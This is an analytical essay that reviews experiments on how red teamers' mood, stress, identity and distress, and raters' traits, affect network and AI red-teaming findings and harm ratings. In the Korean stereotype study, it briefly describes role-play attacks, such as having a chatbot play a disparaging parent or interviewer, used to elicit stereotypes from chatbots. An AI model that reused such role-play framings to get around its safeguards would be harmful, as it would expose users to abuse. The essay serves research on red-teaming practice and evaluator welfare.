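Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that red-teaming AI models is a specialised form of the older practice of network red-teaming. In both, a tester imitates an adversary, looks for a way in and has to decide whether to retry a failed attack. The two are also converging, because companies now build models into larger software systems and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest.

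The comparison between network and AI red teaming has limits. A network flaw usually comes from an isolated mistake, such as a wrong access setting, and a tester who exploits it can normally confirm that she controls the machine. Sinha and colleagues point out that AI models fail in ways that people do not predict and often cannot explain. Network red teams mostly look for harm to an organisation, while AI red teams also look for psychological and social harms, and the material can upset the testers. Experiments on network attackers can therefore reveal something about how people search, when they give up and what they report, but very little about how anyone would rate an abusive or dangerous reply.

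### Decoys and warnings in the Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest of these experiments. The researchers hired professional red teamers through companies in several US states. On average, the participants had worked in cyber security for about eight years. Each was given an identical copy of a simulated company network and had a day to learn as much as they could about valuable targets without spoiling later operations. The researchers set no flags to capture, so participants had to decide what was worth reporting, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

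Some networks in the experiment contained 50 decoys as well as the 50 real computers. A decoy answered scans almost exactly as a real computer would, but every attack on it failed. Some participants read the sentence "There may be deception on the network", whether or not their network had decoys. This warning comes closer than the decoys to changing a psychological state, because it changed only what participants had reason to believe and not the network itself.

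In 2021, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues published the main results for the first day. They analysed 123 of the 139 participants, excluding those whose sessions had technical problems or started late.

| Group | People | Successful attacks reported (average) | Detected attempts at one common attack (average) | People who copied valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 9 |
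| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2 |

Decoys clearly hindered participants. Those on networks with decoys aimed commands at an average of 23 real computers, compared with 32 for those on networks without decoys. On the networks with decoys, 52% of the commands that named a particular computer named a fake one.

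People who faced decoys and had also read the warning made the least progress. They attacked twice as many decoys as people who had not read it (3.4 against 1.7) and touched their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. Some apparently went looking for the trick, and one wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

However, only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy computer, compared with 22 of the others. A useful warning would also help people avoid decoys, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues treat the difference as a further sign of lost progress. If both more and less contact with decoys count as evidence that the warning hindered participants, the evidence is weaker than the number of significant results suggests.

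Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect on performance. This comparison is the study's closest test of a state of mind alone, but it is a weak one. With groups of 35 and 28 people, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if *d* was about 0.7 or more. The averages are also inconclusive, because warned participants reported far fewer successful attacks but the number of detected attempts at the common attack hardly changed.

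The warning may also have failed to change what people believed. Two raters scored participants' written answers about deception from 1 (definitely none) to 5 (definitely some). The average was 3.2 among those who had read the warning and 2.6 among those who had not, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.125). Decoys had a much larger effect on suspicion, raising the average from 2.2 to 3.6. A few people did believe the warning, including one who wrote "This network was filled with deception" about a network that had none. The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy. A real one has faults and broken rules that a suspicious attacker could mistake for traps.

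### Why the network looked secure

The result most relevant to red-team findings comes from participants' end-of-day reports, which the researchers classified by whether they described the network as secure or insecure. Among participants who had read no warning about decoys, significantly more called the network secure when it contained decoys than when it did not (p = 0.030). The unwarned group with decoys split evenly between secure and insecure. In every other group, more than twice as many participants called the network insecure as called it secure.

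All the participants faced the same 50 real computers with the same weaknesses, so the decoys must have shifted the overall verdict. This was dangerous because an owner who believed the reports might have left the weaknesses in place. Adding more red teamers would not have corrected the error, because they would all have faced the same decoys.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that ambiguity made people unwilling to act. They also report more confusion among people who faced decoys, and one participant who had not been told about the decoys called the results "extremely frustrating and somewhat confusing". But testers can wrongly conclude that a network is secure without being confused or frustrated. If 10 of the 50 real computers have a weakness that a tester knows how to exploit, and she attacks 10 computers at random, she has about an 8% chance of finding nothing. Adding 50 decoys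 that can never be broken into raises that chance to 33%. Four times as many calm testers would then finish without a successful attack, and they could reasonably conclude from what they had seen that the network was secure.

The study cannot separate these two explanations, because the decoys gave people misleading evidence and probably also changed how they felt. The researchers asked participants about confusion, self-doubt, confidence, surprise and frustration. Of these, their summary of significant differences between groups includes only confusion and surprise.

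Frustration may still have played a part for some people. In 2019, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reported that, among people facing undisclosed decoys, those who suspected deception less tended to feel more self-doubt (*r* = −0.54). They may have blamed themselves for attacks that could never have worked. Alternatively, people who already doubted themselves may have been less likely to look for another explanation.

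A briefing may also change how people describe their work. The participants who had both decoys and the warning made the least progress, yet 24% of them wrote mainly about failures in their reports, slightly fewer than the 27% in the group with neither. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning gave people an excuse, so they no longer felt responsible for failing. They give no significance test for this comparison, so the evidence is only suggestive. If they are right, an AI company that told its red teamers to expect excellent safeguards might receive more positive reports about equally unsuccessful work.

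The statistical evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers ran many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones "due to space limitations". With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The reporting is also inconsistent. One comparison has a printed p-value of 0.0034, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.034. In the discussion, the researchers call the difference in copied files significant, although its p-value was 0.055. In an appendix, they attribute the difference in verdicts to the group that had read the warning, not the group with undisclosed decoys. Most people who attended the same session were also in the same condition, so anything unusual about a session could have affected the comparison.

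None of this casts much doubt on the main effect of decoys, which appeared at several stages of the attack and always in the same direction. The difference in verdicts comes from a single test and needs to be replicated.

### False signs of success

Shade, Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *The Moonraker Study*, found a similar effect using a different kind of deception. They recruited 59 computer specialists from a technical company, 73% of whom had no red-teaming experience. The participants thought they were there to evaluate a training video. After watching it, they had two and a half hours to break into a small network and retrieve a particular file.

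The researchers' software altered the computers' responses for about half of the participants. It sometimes reported that a failed command had worked, and it corrupted the file the first time participants copied it. Of the participants who received unaltered responses, 63% completed the task, a significantly higher share than in the other group (p = 0.012). Those who finished took an average of 76 minutes with unaltered responses and 106 minutes with altered ones, after the researchers subtracted a delay built into the software.

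People who received false responses reported more confusion and surprise, but not significantly more frustration or doubt. This is some evidence that mood contributed little to the harm the false information caused, although a single questionnaire given to 59 people could easily miss a modest difference. "I couldn't tell if it was me or the network", one participant said afterwards. Even when the researchers asked, only 41% of those the software had deceived thought the system had tried to deceive them.

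Seven people in the deceived group reached the last step without doing everything the task required, and they may have believed they had succeeded. If so, they would have reported a false success in a real exercise. This is the opposite of the error in the Tularosa study, where people overlooked real weaknesses.

Similar mistakes could occur when people red-team a language model. If a hidden filter blocks every attack during the exercise but some customers' versions of the product lack it, the red teamers will report that the product is safer than it is. If the model answers a request for weapon instructions with a convincing but useless recipe, a red teamer without the right expertise may record a success. An organiser who blamed either mistake on tiredness or frustration would miss its actual cause.

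### Cues planted to trigger biases

In the GAMBiT project, Beltz and colleagues tried to exploit attackers' habits of thought by planting cues in a simulated company network. In three rounds between July 2024 and March 2025, 61 skilled hackers each spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from the network. It had 38 virtual machines, 13 of them on the route to the most valuable targets. In two of the rounds, the researchers added cues along that route, including accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights and a note with login details that offered a quick but risky alternative to a slower attack.

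The hackers who faced these cues got less far into the network, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and there was little progress to compare because most participants never got past the second of 12 stages. The other main result is stronger. In the second round with cues, hackers directed 49.5% of their commands at machines on the true route, compared with 67.8% in the round without cues (p = 0.003). This is a large effect, with a *d* of about 0.95 calculated from the means and standard deviations. Its size also depended on participants' skill.

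*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first round with cues ran from July to September 2024, the round without cues from November to January, and the second round with cues in February and March. Because the groups were tested at different times, anything else that changed between rounds could have contributed to the difference between them. The researchers recruited for the last two rounds together, which reduces this problem. But they improved their monitoring from one round to the next, and they asked participants about their feelings every hour only in the last two.

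The cues could have caused the whole difference without triggering a bias. A note containing login details is a reason to try them, and a hacker who does so will use fewer commands elsewhere. Beltz and colleagues acknowledge that it can be rational to go after an account with "admin" in its name, because such accounts often have special rights. When they looked for the behaviour that a particular cue should have produced, they often found no clear change. For instance, hackers who came across the fake administrator accounts were no faster or slower to try to gain extra privileges.

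Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at hacking competitions in Bangkok and Turin, reported in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*. Each participant attacked one website with a misleading cue and a similar one without it, and the researchers varied which site had the cue, so differences in skill or temperament between participants could not easily explain the result. On one site, the cue was a log in which half the entries mentioned a page with no weakness. Participants who saw it spent an average of 31 seconds on pages with no weakness, compared with 10 seconds for those who did not (p = 0.016). The cue on the other site did not significantly divert participants.

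The effect was small compared with the two hours participants spent on the competition. Participants in the comparison condition saw no log, so the result shows that hackers follow up on what they read, which they would do whatever their mood. Hitaj and colleagues also measured participants' feelings between challenges, but left analyzing the answers for later.

### Lasting traits and satisfaction

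GAMBiT's data also allow a comparison between planted cues and lasting differences between people. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* analysed 33 hackers from the last two rounds, who had all taken psychological tests before they started. One test measured whether people stop to question their first, intuitive answer. Hackers who scored one standard deviation higher on it moved between machines 2.3 times as often, relative to how much they scanned the network. The cues did not significantly change how often hackers used the recorded techniques overall (p = 0.189).

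This seems to favour the view that who the evaluators are matters more than their state, but the statistics call for caution. How often hackers used each technique varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model assumed. The paper treats this as making its tests more cautious, but it normally makes results look more certain than they are. After the usual rough correction, none of the 12 individual effects it reports would be significant, although scores on the test of intuitive thinking would still predict the overall mix of techniques. The finding about cues is also narrower than it appears, because the analysis checked only whether cues changed the total amount of activity, not its mix or direction. It therefore does not contradict the finding that hackers strayed from the true route.

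A smaller experiment comes closer to studying mood. In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) gave students unlimited time to find eight weaknesses in a website without telling them how many there were. Of the 17 students whose results they analysed, six stopped because they felt satisfied that they had found everything. Those six found about 25% fewer weaknesses than the others (p = 0.029) and felt prouder and less nervous after the task than before it.

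Red teamers who stop early because they are satisfied with their work would systematically miss flaws. However, the researchers did not manipulate satisfaction. They grouped the students by what they wrote after stopping, so knowing less about websites could explain both why some students found fewer weaknesses and why they were less aware of what they had missed. The changes in feeling were measured in six people, using a questionnaire that normally covers 20 emotions, one of which would be expected to change significantly by chance.

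Yang and colleagues also tried to make the students cautious by offering to let them keep their winnings instead of risking them on another challenge, but no student accepted. One student said the time pressure had made ideas come faster.

### Mood, stress and identity

None of these experiments randomly assigned red teamers to a mood, a level of stress or a reminder of their identity. In most, the researchers changed the network or the information in it, and any change in the red teamers' feelings accompanied that. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how a tense week or an argument with a colleague would affect a team's findings.

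ReSCIND, the research programme behind GAMBiT, starts from the hypothesis that attackers experience emotions which a defender could detect and use, according to *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025). That study looked for signs of loss aversion in notes that professionals kept during a two-day attack. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) comes from the same programme. Inferring a bias from behaviour is useful to a defender, but it does not show that a temporary psychological state caused the behaviour.

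Beltz and colleagues originally hoped to push attackers into worse decisions by overwhelming them with stress and emotion. They describe one hacker who spent more time on the planted cues towards the end of the second day, and suggest that time pressure, frustration and fatigue might have built up. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the hacker may not have come across some of the cues until then, and say the idea needs more research.

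Some of the necessary data already exist. The hourly questionnaires from GAMBiT's last two rounds could show whether hackers who reported frustration tried fewer approaches in the next hour. In the Tularosa study, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues recorded heart rate and sweating and asked participants how they had slept. They planned in 2019 to test whether confusion and frustration went with worse performance. Such analyses would be a good start, but a failing attack can both frustrate a hacker and leave them with fewer options. The same problem affects surveys at the US National Security Agency, which Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite as linking frustration, fatigue and mental workload to less effective work by cyber operators.

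The experiments are even less informative about identity. Most Tularosa participants were men, and the researchers did not vary whether participants were prompted to think about their gender. The researchers also promised not to share individual results with employers, and each participant worked alone behind a divider. These sensible protections also removed much of what might cause stereotype threat.

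## What AI red teamers experience and whether it changes their findings

People who red-team a language model may spend hours trying to get abuse or instructions for violence out of it, and then have to read the results. This probably affects them at least some of the time, whereas breaking into a simulated company network can be frustrating but is rarely upsetting. There is some evidence that red teaming changes evaluators' psychological state, but very little on whether that change alters what they find or how severely they rate it.

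### Attacking a stereotype about oneself

Kim and colleagues report the most direct measurements in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They asked 20 students and graduates of regional Korean universities to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots, usually ChatGPT, to express the *jibangdae* stereotype about people like them.

From 117 applicants, Kim and colleagues wanted people who could describe times when the stereotype had upset them. They also gave applicants a questionnaire about trauma and turned away seven who reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep, emotional numbness or constant watchfulness. So the participants were probably more sensitive to the stereotype than most graduates of regional universities, but they did not include the most vulnerable applicants.

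Participants answered the same questions just before and just after the attacks:

| Measure | Change | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge one by the stereotype) | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (how one values one's group and thinks others value it) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
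| Personal self-esteem | Fell slightly | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive feelings | Fell slightly | 0.09 | 0.708 |

The last two effect sizes follow from the reported test statistics. All six are the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, so they are not comparable with a *d* for two separate groups. If everyone's distress rose by about the same small amount, this kind of effect size would be very large.

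The increases in distress, negative feelings and stigma consciousness would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing six measures, but the fall in collective self-esteem would not. Kim and colleagues describe personal self-esteem as stable, but some participants' self-esteem may well have suffered. With 20 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if its effect size was about 0.66 or more.

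Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One reported a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Others felt hurt, drained or ashamed. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short, and most were keen to take part again.

The study had no comparison group, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, and people may feel worse after any task that hard. Before giving their first answers, they had also sat through a 20-minute introduction with examples of discriminatory AI, so those answers may not reflect how they usually felt. A second group could have attacked the same chatbots over a stereotype about someone else, and a third could have read the insulting replies without having to elicit them. Without those groups, the study shows that people felt worse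 after the session but not which part of it was responsible.

The rise in stigma consciousness is the result most relevant to identity salience. The task itself probably reminded participants of their identity, so removing an identity question from the sign-up form might not have prevented this. Stereotype threat theory predicts that such reminders lower performance, in which case participants might have got worse as the session went on. Instead, they struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success. But they were also learning a new skill, and the benefit of practice could easily have hidden a small loss.

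### How the experience helped

Participants used what they knew about discrimination to design their attacks. One, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then disparages the graduate to a friend on the phone. Another participant used role-play in five of eight attacks, changing the speaker from a job interviewer to a member of an online forum to someone's blind date.

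The red teamers also used their feelings as a guide. When a reply made them uneasy in a way they recognised from real life, they took it as a sign that they were close to something and asked a follow-up question, where a calmer person might have moved on. If their accounts are accurate, an organiser who kept them from feeling anything would also have removed one of the ways they decided what to pursue.

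Participants judged 52 of their 82 attacks successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. It is hard to know how much of this success came from their experience, because they had templates for several kinds of attack, they scored their own results, and no outsiders attempted the same task. Participants believed that outsiders would have done worse, and they may be right, but Kim and colleagues call for a direct comparison.

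Their feelings could also have affected their ratings, though not in a consistent direction. Many participants tried to set their discomfort aside, and some made themselves classify a reply that hurt them as safe because it cited statistics. One felt "overpowered by logic", and a few began to wonder whether the stereotype was true. Both the effort to be objective and the loss of confidence might have led them to miss harmful replies. But many participants also judged a reply more harmful when it sounded realistic and human, perhaps partly because such replies hurt more. Nobody measured whether any of this changed the scores.

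### What people who do the work report

Forty-five minutes is a short session, and professionals may do this work for months. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red teaming, and most of them did other content work too, so it is hard to tell which job caused their problems.

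One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then shared what they had learned with the team. Zhang and colleagues describe moral injury, which is distress from acting against one's own values, and report that the better people were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. Some of the Korean participants had similar reactions. One was angry at how well her attack had worked, and another felt relieved when the chatbot refused.

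Red-team findings can cause distress, which makes it harder to study whether distress affects findings. A network attacker is likely to get frustrated when attacks fail, but someone red-teaming a chatbot may be upset by attacks that succeed. If a company's most distressed red teamers reported the most flaws, the company might conclude that distress helped them find flaws, even if finding the flaws had caused the distress.

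The survey results were milder than the interviews. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts scored 2.6 on a seven-point frequency scale. People who spent more hours a week on harmful content slept worse (*r* = 0.36), as did those who worked on it in longer stretches (*r* = 0.43). Red teamers had less exposure than most, with a median of 15 hours a week and an hour and a half at a time, while about 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours a week.

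Pendse and colleagues think hours of exposure are only part of the problem, because red teamers help create the material they read. They did not interview red teamers, but they cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real, and still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker, but still present, when the character communicated only by text. This makes it more plausible that typing abuse to a chatbot could be stressful, although giving shocks for wrong answers is a rather different act.

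Working conditions also matter. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team AI systems or work closely with red teamers. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One red teamer said staff were responsible for their own mental health, and another compared repetitive labelling of harmful material to being a subject in psychological experiments for an hour or two.

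A woman at a technology company told Ren and colleagues that the team checking AI-generated pornography had once been mostly men. Men who found the work uncomfortable moved to other tasks or left, and managers replaced them with women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is one person's account, but it shows why a change in a team's ratings from one year to the next can be hard to interpret. If the ratings became more lenient, the team might have become hardened to the material, or the people who rated it most severely might have left.

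### Why Anthropic's reviewers reported so little distress

Anthropic's 2022 findings were much more positive. Ganguli and colleagues asked the people who reviewed its red-team transcripts how the work had made them feel, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). Average ratings for negative feelings were low: 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. Ratings were higher for attentive (1.73) and active (1.33), and one reviewer called the tasks "so fun".

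Pendse and colleagues contrast this result with reports of distress from other red teamers. But the survey covered reviewing transcripts, not attacking the models, so it is weak evidence about the 324 workers who made the attacks. It was also small, with 49 responses from 15 people, collected somewhat sporadically because the researchers sent out the questionnaire by hand. An average of 0.31 could mean that 15 responses were 1 and the rest 0 or, much more worryingly, that five were 3 and the rest 0.

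Even so, there are good reasons why Anthropic's reviewers might have felt better than the Korean participants:

- Reviewers did not have to think of the abuse or type it. Anthropic considered reviewing the riskier task, because attackers could choose their own topics, but a reviewer has less reason to feel responsible for what the model produced.
- Anthropic gave the reviewing to a small group it already knew well, while Kim and colleagues looked for people whom the stereotype had hurt.
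- Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it. They also earned at least $20 an hour however many transcripts they read, and could talk to one another and to the researchers in a shared chat channel.
- Most of what they read was not about them. The Korean participants spent the whole session on insults to their own group, and some felt that the chatbot was voicing what society secretly thought.
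- The models were worse. The Korean participants sometimes laughed at a chatbot's bluntness at first, but stopped finding it funny as the replies became more realistic. Anthropic's 2022 models probably produced fewer replies that felt like a real person's contempt.

The length of the work cannot be the main explanation, because Anthropic planned to send its survey after every 100 conversations, which would take far longer than 45 minutes. The studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured a change in how people felt, while Anthropic asked only how people felt afterwards. Reviewers may also have been reluctant to complain to the people paying them, even though their responses were anonymous.

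Letting raters skip transcripts could itself affect the findings. If the people most upset by a transcript skip it, the remaining ratings come from people who are more comfortable reading it, and they may score it less severely. An organiser should therefore record who skipped what, though this isn't a reason to make people read everything.

### Signs that feelings affect the work

A few people have said that the work affects their judgement or their choice of attacks. One content worker, who sometimes spent most of a day reading reports of toxic material, told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to it could cloud their judgement. Another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. A hardened rater would presumably flag less material and a hypersensitive one more, so even if these self-reports are accurate, it is unclear which way a panel's average would move.

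Some red teamers also change how they work to protect themselves. One used a prepared list of prompts, partly because it was reassuring not to have written them. That may be a sensible way to cope, but a team that relied on such a list might miss flaws that only new attacks would expose.

Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, watched 11 professionals use a tool that helps them attack a model in the voice of an invented person. The participants were more reluctant to escalate to harmful content when they wrote in the first person than when they described someone else. This is probably the closest anyone has come to seeing discomfort limit a red teamer's search. But the participants wrote their own personas, and those who chose the first person may have had a milder attack in mind from the start. A persona is also a way of doing the task, so even if the researchers had randomly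 assigned which kind to write, a difference in the attacks would not prove that feelings had caused it.

Pressure from managers is a more obvious influence on findings. An outsourced red teamer told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win. In another project, red teamers found a serious flaw in weather-prediction software. The defenders could not fix it, and the red teamers' leaders ordered them to stop attacking. Red teamers in that position are probably stressed and will probably report fewer flaws, but the order to stop is enough to explain the missing flaws. Researchers who only compared stressed teams with calm ones could easily mistake the effect of bad management for an effect of stress.

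### The experiment nobody has published

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned AI red teamers to a mood, a level of stress or a reminder of their identity, and then compared what they found. Nor does anyone seem to have compared the same red teamers' findings on good and bad days. Most studies of red teamers' feelings did not measure their output. Kim and colleagues recorded both, and found that people who felt more frustrated by the task had a larger increase in negative feelings (*r* = 0.54), but they do not report whether the participants whose distress rose most found more flaws or fewer.

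The closest controlled test varied the red-teaming instructions rather than the evaluators' psychological state. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which used human red teamers, and identified 13 ways the instructions differed. These included the expertise required, the time allowed and the incentives, but not how evaluators felt. They then took the instructions from five exercises with human red teamers, including Anthropic's and the Korean study, and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI model followed each of the 45 versions to make 100 attacks on each of five other models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

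Instructions that named a harm very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those that named it in moderate detail. Instructions with examples also produced more successful attacks, while those that defined harm produced fewer. These last two results are less certain because Feffer and colleagues compared five sets of instructions that already differed in many other ways, rather than adding or removing examples and definitions.

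Feffer and colleagues changed the instructions while keeping the attacker and the method the same. Their result supports the view that instructions matter, but the attackers were AI models, so it can't show whether instructions matter more than a human red teamer's mood. A similar experiment on stress would also need someone who didn't know which red teamers were stressed to score the results. Otherwise, a change in what red teamers count as a failure could be mistaken for a better search.

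Until someone runs that experiment, nobody can say whether distress improves red-team findings, worsens them, or has no effect. The small studies so far suggest different effects. The Korean participants' unease seems to have helped their search, while the professionals Deng and colleagues observed held back when they wrote in the first person.

Employers do not need to know whether distress affects findings before they protect red teamers. Pendse and colleagues base their case for protection on the right to a safe workplace, which applies either way. This argument is safer than one based on accuracy, because if unhappy red teamers turned out to find more flaws, an employer who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to keep them unhappy.

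Employers should also be careful about judging workers' need for support by how many of them use it. Gillespie and colleagues describe a public red-teaming event whose organisers called it safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. People may stay away because they are embarrassed or don't realise they need help. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, all nine red teamers had access to professional support, but only five had used it.

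## What changes a harm rating

Most studies of how people rate harm focus on hateful and abusive text, because companies train automatic filters on people's labels of it. These studies mainly compare different kinds of raters. A few experiments changed the raters' situation instead, and those are more useful for judging how a temporary psychological state could affect ratings.

### Ability and threshold

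A psychological state could lower d′, a rater's ability to tell harmful output from harmless output, or move her criterion, *c*. Suppose three raters each read 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies:

| Rater | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | d′ | *c* | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80 | 20 | 1.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Irritated | 90 | 34 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 124 |
| Exhausted | 70 | 30 | 1.0 | 0 | 100 |

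The irritated rater distinguishes harmful from harmless replies as well as the calm rater does, but she reports a success rate of 62% instead of 50%. An organiser who checked only accuracy would hardly notice, because the irritated rater is right 78% of the time and the calm rater 80%. The exhausted rater makes many more mistakes than the calm one but reports the same success rate. Her extra misses and false alarms cancel out, but only because half the replies are harmful.

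Real raters' thresholds can shift substantially. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, asked 109 crowdworkers to look for misogyny in tweets about seven public figures. Each worker first labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then labelled another 15 as either "not hate speech" or one of five kinds of hate speech, such as threats and sexualised abuse.

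In the first round, workers flagged 50% of the tweets that the researchers' experts considered hateful and 28% of the others. In the second round they flagged 75% and 50%. The published counts give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 in the first round and 0.7 in the second, while the threshold for flagging (*c*) fell from 0.3 to −0.3. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers caught more of the hateful tweets in the second round, but false alarms rose almost as much. Offering five ways to say yes and one way to say no seems to have lowered the threshold without making workers much better at telling hateful tweets from others. These figures pool all the workers. Everyone also did the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed.

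### Lasting differences between raters

For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind collected 8,360 conversations in which red teamers tried to make a chatbot break its rules. When an attack targeted people of a particular race or gender, the raters usually belonged to that group, but the researchers also gave some of these conversations to outsiders. Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For the rule against stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, not a significant difference.

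Raters from both groups judged only 17% of these conversations, so the two groups were mostly judging different material. The combined figures are also unreliable. The paper gives the share of cases in which outsiders saw a broken rule as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, but neither is consistent with the 41% that the table gives for each rule.

Weidinger and colleagues also had members of the targeted group carry out half of the attacks, and found no significant difference in success between them and outsiders. The Korean red teamers whose attacks targeted the *jibangdae* stereotype, a prejudice against graduates of regional universities, believed that outsiders would have done worse. Weidinger and colleagues' result doesn't support that belief, although this prejudice may be harder for an outsider to imitate than racism or sexism.

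Raters' beliefs can matter more than their group membership. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts, five of them prejudiced against Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist (*r* = −0.57, equivalent to a *d* of about 1.4). Those who thought hate speech was harmful rated them as more racist (*r* = 0.53). Black raters found the posts only slightly more offensive than White raters did (*d* = 0.30) and not significantly more racist. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found a similar pattern, but fewer associations were significant.

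The raters with racist beliefs were, however, more likely than others to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The effect of a rater's politics can also vary between tasks. Conservatives in this research rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did, but right-leaning workers in Hettiachchi and colleagues' study flagged about 42% of tweets as hate speech in the first round, compared with 29% for left-leaning workers. An organiser therefore can't correct for a rater's politics by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

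The evidence that a rater's race and age affect harm ratings is weaker than it first appears. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. The participants matched the US population in sex, age and race. Black raters scored comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly.

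Pei and Jurgens allowed for differences between comments but not for differences between individual raters. Each person rated about 50 comments, so one unusually severe rater could count as 50 pieces of evidence about her group. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed these ratings with a separate term for each rater. In their analysis, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so race and age may still matter. But the original analysis made the differences between groups look more certain than they were.

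Maurer and colleagues also analysed three other collections of ratings. In one, raters' attitudes to the comment they were rating were the only characteristics that predicted scores in all three samples the team drew from it. People gave lower toxicity ratings to comments they were fine with seeing and higher ones to comments they thought a site should remove. This link is not very surprising, because asking whether a site should remove a comment is close to asking how toxic it is.

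Some demographic differences appeared only with certain content. In Pei and Jurgens's data, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In another collection, women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution. A comparison of average scores could miss both patterns.

Half of Pei and Jurgens's raters finished all 50 comments within 13 minutes, so the separate term for each rater combines her usual severity with her mood at the time. Some of the apparent variation between people might be variation in the same person from day to day. To find out, researchers would need the same people to rate similar material on several occasions.

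### Bias or information

Weidinger and colleagues treat experience of discrimination as a form of expertise and argue that a majority vote can hide what the targeted people notice. The reasons their raters gave support this. Members of the targeted group more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. If the targeted group differed only in having a lower threshold, its members would probably have flagged more of everything. Someone who has never been the target of an indirect insult may not recognize it, so an outsider's lower rating could reflect ignorance.

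Some lasting differences between raters come from something other than expertise. If a rater sees little racism in an anti-Black post because she holds racist beliefs, her rating reflects those beliefs rather than how the post affects Black readers. If an organiser weighted all ratings equally, ratings like hers would lower the reported harm. A member of the targeted group can also be wrong, for instance if repeated insults have led her to expect prejudice in an innocent reply.

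Deciding whose disagreement counts as expertise can build the organiser's politics into the finding, but how much a rater's group membership matters depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. If it is meant to show how people insulted by a model's output would react, those people's ratings are direct evidence and an outsider's are a guess. If it is meant to show whether the output broke a written rule, group membership matters only because it helps a rater understand the text, and other people can check her reasons. In Weidinger and colleagues' procedure, when two raters were at least two points apart on the four-point scale, a third read both explanations before giving another rating.

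A bad night's sleep is much harder to defend as a source of information, because it has no bearing on who is harmed by the output. The case of identity salience is less clear. Reminding a woman of her gender might help her recognise a veiled insult, or it might make her worry about seeming oversensitive. As with the Korean red teamers, the task itself probably reminded the targeted group in the DeepMind study of their identity, so the gap between 50% and 41% could partly reflect that reminder.

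### The author's identity and the order of the items

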